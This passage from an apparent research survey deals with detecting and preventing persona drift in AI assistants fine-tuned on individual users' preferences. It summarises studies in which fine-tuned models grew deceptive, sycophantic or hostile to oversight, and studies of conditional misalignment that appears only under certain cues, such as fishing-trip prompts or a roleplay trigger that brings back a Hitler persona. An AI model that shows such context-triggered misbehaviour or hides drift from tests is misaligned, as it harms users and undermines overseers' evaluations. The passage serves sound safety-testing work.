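| Selected ordinary data | Examples, and misaligned models to score them | Harmful advice, algebra, Faroese |
| ORPO | Pairs of chosen and rejected answers | Harmless tasks, with unsafe rejected answers |
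| Adapter correction | The model before and after assistant training | Harmless instructions with 5% unsafe answers |

None of these experiments trained a model on one person's preferences. Sun and colleagues tested a safeguard on personalized models, but it works while the model is answering, by restoring the model's internal representation of a fact when the user's history has distorted it. The training methods also can't prevent the flattery that Wang and colleagues found when they put a profile in the prompt, because that happens without any change to the weights.

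Some of the methods are hard to use with very little data. Kaczér and colleagues added 270 ordinary examples to 5,400, or 5%. The same share of Ruth's 20 choices is one example. The developer would have to add far more ordinary examples than her data contains, and these might outweigh her taste. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' clean examples would also have to come from somewhere else, such as a shared collection in several styles.

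The strength of a defence is hard to set without manual review, because a service would have to choose one value for everybody, and Kaczér and colleagues found that most of the methods were very sensitive to that value. Tuning it on typical users could easily produce a penalty that hardly affects them but prevents Ruth's assistant from learning archaic English. Tests for choosing the strength should therefore include users with very unusual tastes, even if those users are invented.

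For a service that trains on personal scores, I would start with short training runs, a shared set of ordinary examples that includes friendly disagreement, and a KL penalty on subjects where the user hasn't asked for a change. Ordinary examples and a KL penalty both worked reasonably well with reinforcement learning in the one small test, and neither requires a complete list of bad traits. I would add an inoculation prompt or adapter for flattery, because that is the trait users are most likely to reward. Preventative steering seems better suited to training on fixed answers, such as Ruth's back issues, because the steering vector can't change the answers the model learns from.

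## How can persona drift be detected in a personal model?

Ruth's adapter needs to be checked for drift whichever training method the developer uses. Suppose her assistant wrongly approves of skipping medication in 3% of its answers. That figure alone doesn't show drift, because the original assistant might do so just as often, and so might any adapter trained on album reviews.

A sound test therefore compares at least three models: the original assistant, the one tuned to Ruth, and a control tuned for just as long on the same prompts but with a typical user's choices. Comparing Ruth's model with the original shows how much the tuning changed, and comparing it with the control shows how much of that change came from her taste.

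The test questions should cover subjects outside her taste, because she wanted glowing answers about albums, so those answers aren't evidence of drift. The developer should also measure ability and coherence separately, because a model that has become worse at everything will give worse advice even if its persona hasn't changed.

### Eight behaviours instead of one score

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that follows most of this design. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abuse, hostility to human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 adapters.

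Control adapters were also trained on good answers. For twelve of the datasets, the controls used the same prompts as the harmful versions. On EMERGE's scale, the harmful data raised misbehaviour by 0.233 on average, while the controls lowered it by 0.023. The exception was the control for insecure code, which used mostly different prompts. In one model it raised misbehaviour by 0.275, while no other control raised it by more than 0.090, which shows why the prompts should match.

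To keep the test outside the training subject, the researchers sorted the items into fifteen categories and removed every item on a subject that even one training example touched on. For Ruth, this would remove questions about music but keep those about medicine.

Two language models judged the answers. For each behaviour, the researchers took the share of coherent answers that showed it before tuning, r, and after tuning, r′. The normalized change is

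Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

If sycophancy rises from 20% to 36%, Δ is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, meaning the model has moved a fifth of the way from its starting rate to 100%. A negative Δ means the behaviour became rarer. The formula makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a modest change look large when the starting rate is high. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers to 70% of the deception items, so a rise of about 12 percentage points became a Δ of 0.425. A developer should look at the raw rates as well.

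The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Δ, all behaviours | Δ, sycophancy | Δ, deception | Ability | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
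| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Size doesn't explain the order. Ministral changed the most, but it also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions, so part of its score may reflect damage rather than a new character.

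Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture may be the reason. In 48 of its 64 layers, a component other than ordinary attention passes information between words. The adapters didn't modify that component, so they may have had less effect than in the other models.

Another of their results supports this caution. Training the model on sycophantic answers did not make it more sycophantic (−0.001), and training it on invented facts did not make it invent more of them (0.000). These checks used only 71 and 23 questions, on subjects absent from the training data, but they suggest that the model may not have learned the behaviours it was trained on. A developer should therefore confirm that Ruth's assistant has learned to write "thou" before concluding that the tuning had no side effects.

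The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so their error bars reflect the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs, which can be considerable. EMERGE's collection includes Woodruff's unpopular tastes, but they weren't among the thirteen datasets in this comparison.

Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 adapters the eight open questions from the insecure-code study. The share of misaligned answers correlated strongly with the overall amount of change (0.84), but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of adapters with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on one set of wrong maths answers raised deception by 0.31 but produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions. These results add to Gupta and colleagues' doubts about relying on a single rate.

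Testing for sycophancy, the trait most likely to matter for Ruth, also requires more than one type of question. Averaged over all the adapters, sycophancy rose by 0.248 on questions where users stated their politics, but by only 0.005 when users challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" A developer who tested only with the challenge would have missed the change.

### Drift that appears only in familiar contexts

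A broad set of questions can still miss drift if none of them resembles what the user normally asks. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary and the rest were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as one from a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

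Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations made the effect stronger. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour stayed below 0.4% on general questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for its answer in a code template. The template brought out the same broad range of harmful answers as in the original experiments, not just insecure code.

These experiments also suggest that a request explaining the behaviour may confine a change instead of preventing it. Using general questions, Dubiński and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that insecure code does no broad harm when users have asked for it, for instance to teach a class. But when they added a note about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 7.1%, though GPT-4o's was only 0.3%. Ruth asks for her admiring reviews, so her assistant could behave normally in general and still be too approving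 whenever a question looks like work for the newsletter.

The cues can be hard to guess. In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally have taught it to act as Hitler when a question had a particular format. They added an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which mostly suppressed the persona in later use. But the persona returned with the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the "funny" prompt, how often it returned ranged from 0% to 90% across training runs. If a developer inoculates Ruth's assistant against flattery, the tests should include prompts that mention flattery, even those that forbid it.

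This evidence all comes from small-scale supervised fine-tuning, mostly on harmful data, so it can't show how large the effect would be with Ruth's choices. The point about test design applies more widely. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examines seven training setups and warns that whether a test keeps or removes patterns from the training data can change the results.

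The developer should test both the personal model and the original assistant with and without the user's profile and memories. The table gives hypothetical rates of bad medical advice.

| | No profile or memories | Ruth's profile and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 1% | 3% |
| Assistant with Ruth's adapter | 1% | 9% |

Without her profile, the adapter looks harmless because the rate stays at 1%. Adding the profile raises the original assistant's rate by 2 percentage points and the tuned assistant's by 8, so the combination adds 6 points that neither the adapter nor the profile causes alone. A developer who compared only the original assistant without the profile (1%) and the tuned assistant with it (9%) would wrongly blame the adapter for the whole increase.

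The style of the question should vary too. Ruth might ask about her tablets in modern English, in archaic English, or in the middle of a request to polish a newsletter column that tells touring musicians to skip their tablets.

### Screening the data before training

Spotting risky preference data before training on it would take less work than detecting drift afterward. An ordinary safety filter can catch explicitly harmful answers, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

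*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on false but otherwise harmless answers. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. With maths answers, making the training answers more wrong raised the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions from 4% to over 60%.

The researchers then trained models on false versions of 12 recent events, using two datasets for each event. One was generated by a model told simply to assert the false version, and the other by a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors detected the falsehoods better, but they gave similar results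 for both kinds of dataset, so they didn't show which would cause more misalignment.

If a model internally represents a nu metal album as bad, training it to call the album a masterpiece might resemble training it to say something it doesn't believe, even though liking nu metal isn't a factual error. Nobody seems to have tested this. Keeping Ruth's request in the training prompt might help, because the model would then be praising the album for her rather than making a claim about it.

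*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict the damage from fine-tuning. Its benchmark contains more than 5,000 forecasts covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. A failure counted only if it rose by more than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data did about as well as guessing. The best method had a language model rate how consistently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, then combined this with how common the failure usually was and how often the original model already showed it. This method was right 69.7% of the time on a test set split evenly between failures and non-failures.

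That is useful for a researcher choosing between datasets, but not for screening a million people. Suppose 1% of a million personal datasets would cause drift, and the screen correctly classifies 70% of both the harmful and the harmless ones. It would flag 7,000 of the 10,000 harmful datasets, along with 297,000 harmless ones. Only about 2.3% of the flagged datasets would cause drift. The benchmark's datasets also had at least a thousand examples, whereas Ruth has made 20 choices.

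A simpler check is to look for a pattern across a user's pairs. Each of Ruth's choices may be harmless, but the developer can count how often she picked the draft that agreed with her more. If agreement didn't matter to her, she would have only about a 2% chance of picking that draft in 15 or more of 20 pairs. But among a million such users, about 21,000 would reach that count by chance. A high count is therefore a reason to add examples of friendly disagreement to her training data, or to test her model more closely, but not to refuse her a personal model.

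### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the original assistant gives bad medical advice in 1% of its answers, and the developer wants to know whether a personal model has reached 3%. Checking a hundred answers isn't enough, because a model with a 3% rate would give no bad answers in about 5% of such checks (0.97¹⁰⁰).

A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

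The 1.96 sets the usual 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, in either direction. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ at 0.01 and p₂ at 0.03, n is 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 770 answers from each model.

The developer can save some of this work by measuring the original assistant very precisely once and using the result for everyone. Then 340 answers from the personal model are enough, and the model fails if 8 or more are bad. An unchanged model would fail about 2% of the time, and one that truly gives bad answers 3% of the time would fail about 80% of the time. The shortcut doesn't work when Ruth's profile is in the prompt, because the developer then has to test the original assistant with her profile too.

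These figures assume that every answer comes from a different question. Ten answers to the same question tend to be similar, so they provide less information than answers to ten different questions. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many answers, or more than 4,000 from each model, so it is better to write more questions.

### A plan for a million personal models

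Testing one behaviour both with and without the profile takes 340 + 770 + 770 = 1,880 answers, so testing eight behaviours takes about 15,000. Testing a million personal models this way would take about 15 billion. A service could instead run a smaller check on every model and the full test on only a few thousand. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Models | What the service runs | Purpose |
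|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 50 neutral questions, measured with persona vectors | Find large changes cheaply |
| 2,000 chosen at random | The full test, with and without the profile | Estimate how common drift is |
| 2,000 of the 10,000 most atypical | The full test, a matched control, and questions in the user's own style | Find problems that the random sample would miss |
| Any model that fails | New questions on the behaviour that failed | Remove false alarms before a rollback |

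The service could check for drift with little computation by measuring how far a model's activations have moved along persona vectors. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did this with eight vectors while each tuned model answered 50 neutral questions. Both the movement and misalignment grew as the training data became more wrong. This suggests that the method could give a rough warning of drift, but only in traits that the developer has chosen in advance. The service could also compare the probabilities that a model gives to a good and a bad reply, which takes less computation than generating answers and needs no judge. EMERGE includes tests of this type, but Domingues and colleagues haven't yet published results from them.

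The random sample would contain only about 20 of the 10,000 most atypical users, which is too few to measure how often drift affects people like Ruth. Testing 2,000 of these atypical users separately would show whether drift is more common among them, and comparing them with the matched controls would show whether their tastes are responsible.

If a test checks eight behaviours, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, about one unchanged model in six would fail on at least one of them. A second test with new questions removes nearly all of these false alarms. But a model that has changed would fail both tests only 64% of the time if they were the same size, so the second test should be larger.

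If the failure is confirmed, the service can restore Ruth's most recent adapter that passed. If none did, it can use the original assistant with her text profile and rank the drafts by her personal score. This keeps her choices and much of her style while the developer retrains the adapter. The service should tell her about the switch, since her reviews may sound different. If the table of profiles and adapters shows that the profile is the problem, unloading the adapter won't help, and she needs to see and edit the profile.

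### Privacy and unusual taste

Testing with Ruth's profile means using private information, possibly including her blood pressure. The service can run the tests automatically, keep only the number of failures, and delete the answers, which may repeat details from her profile. The records could identify her even without her name, because few other people write about nu metal in seventeenth-century English. If staff need to read examples, they should ask her permission or recreate the failure with an invented user who has similar tastes.

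The plan also scrutinizes atypical users more, which is fair only if a flag leads to a better test rather than a penalty. The flag should be attached to the model and expire when the service replaces that model. It shouldn't become a note on Ruth's account that she is a risky customer.

Her adapter's style will be far from the average, so a check that measures distance from the average will flag the style she asked for. The service should instead measure changes in specific traits on subjects she didn't tune. A judge model may also give blunt, archaic answers lower scores because of their style, as one did with swearing. To reduce this bias, another model can rewrite each answer in plain modern English before the judge scores it, with a person checking that the rewriting doesn't soften bad advice.

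Before launch, the developer could try the whole procedure on a few hundred invented users with odd but harmless tastes. If these users' models fail the test more often than the controls do, but people who read the answers find only strange prose, the developer needs to fix the test before using it on Ruth's model.
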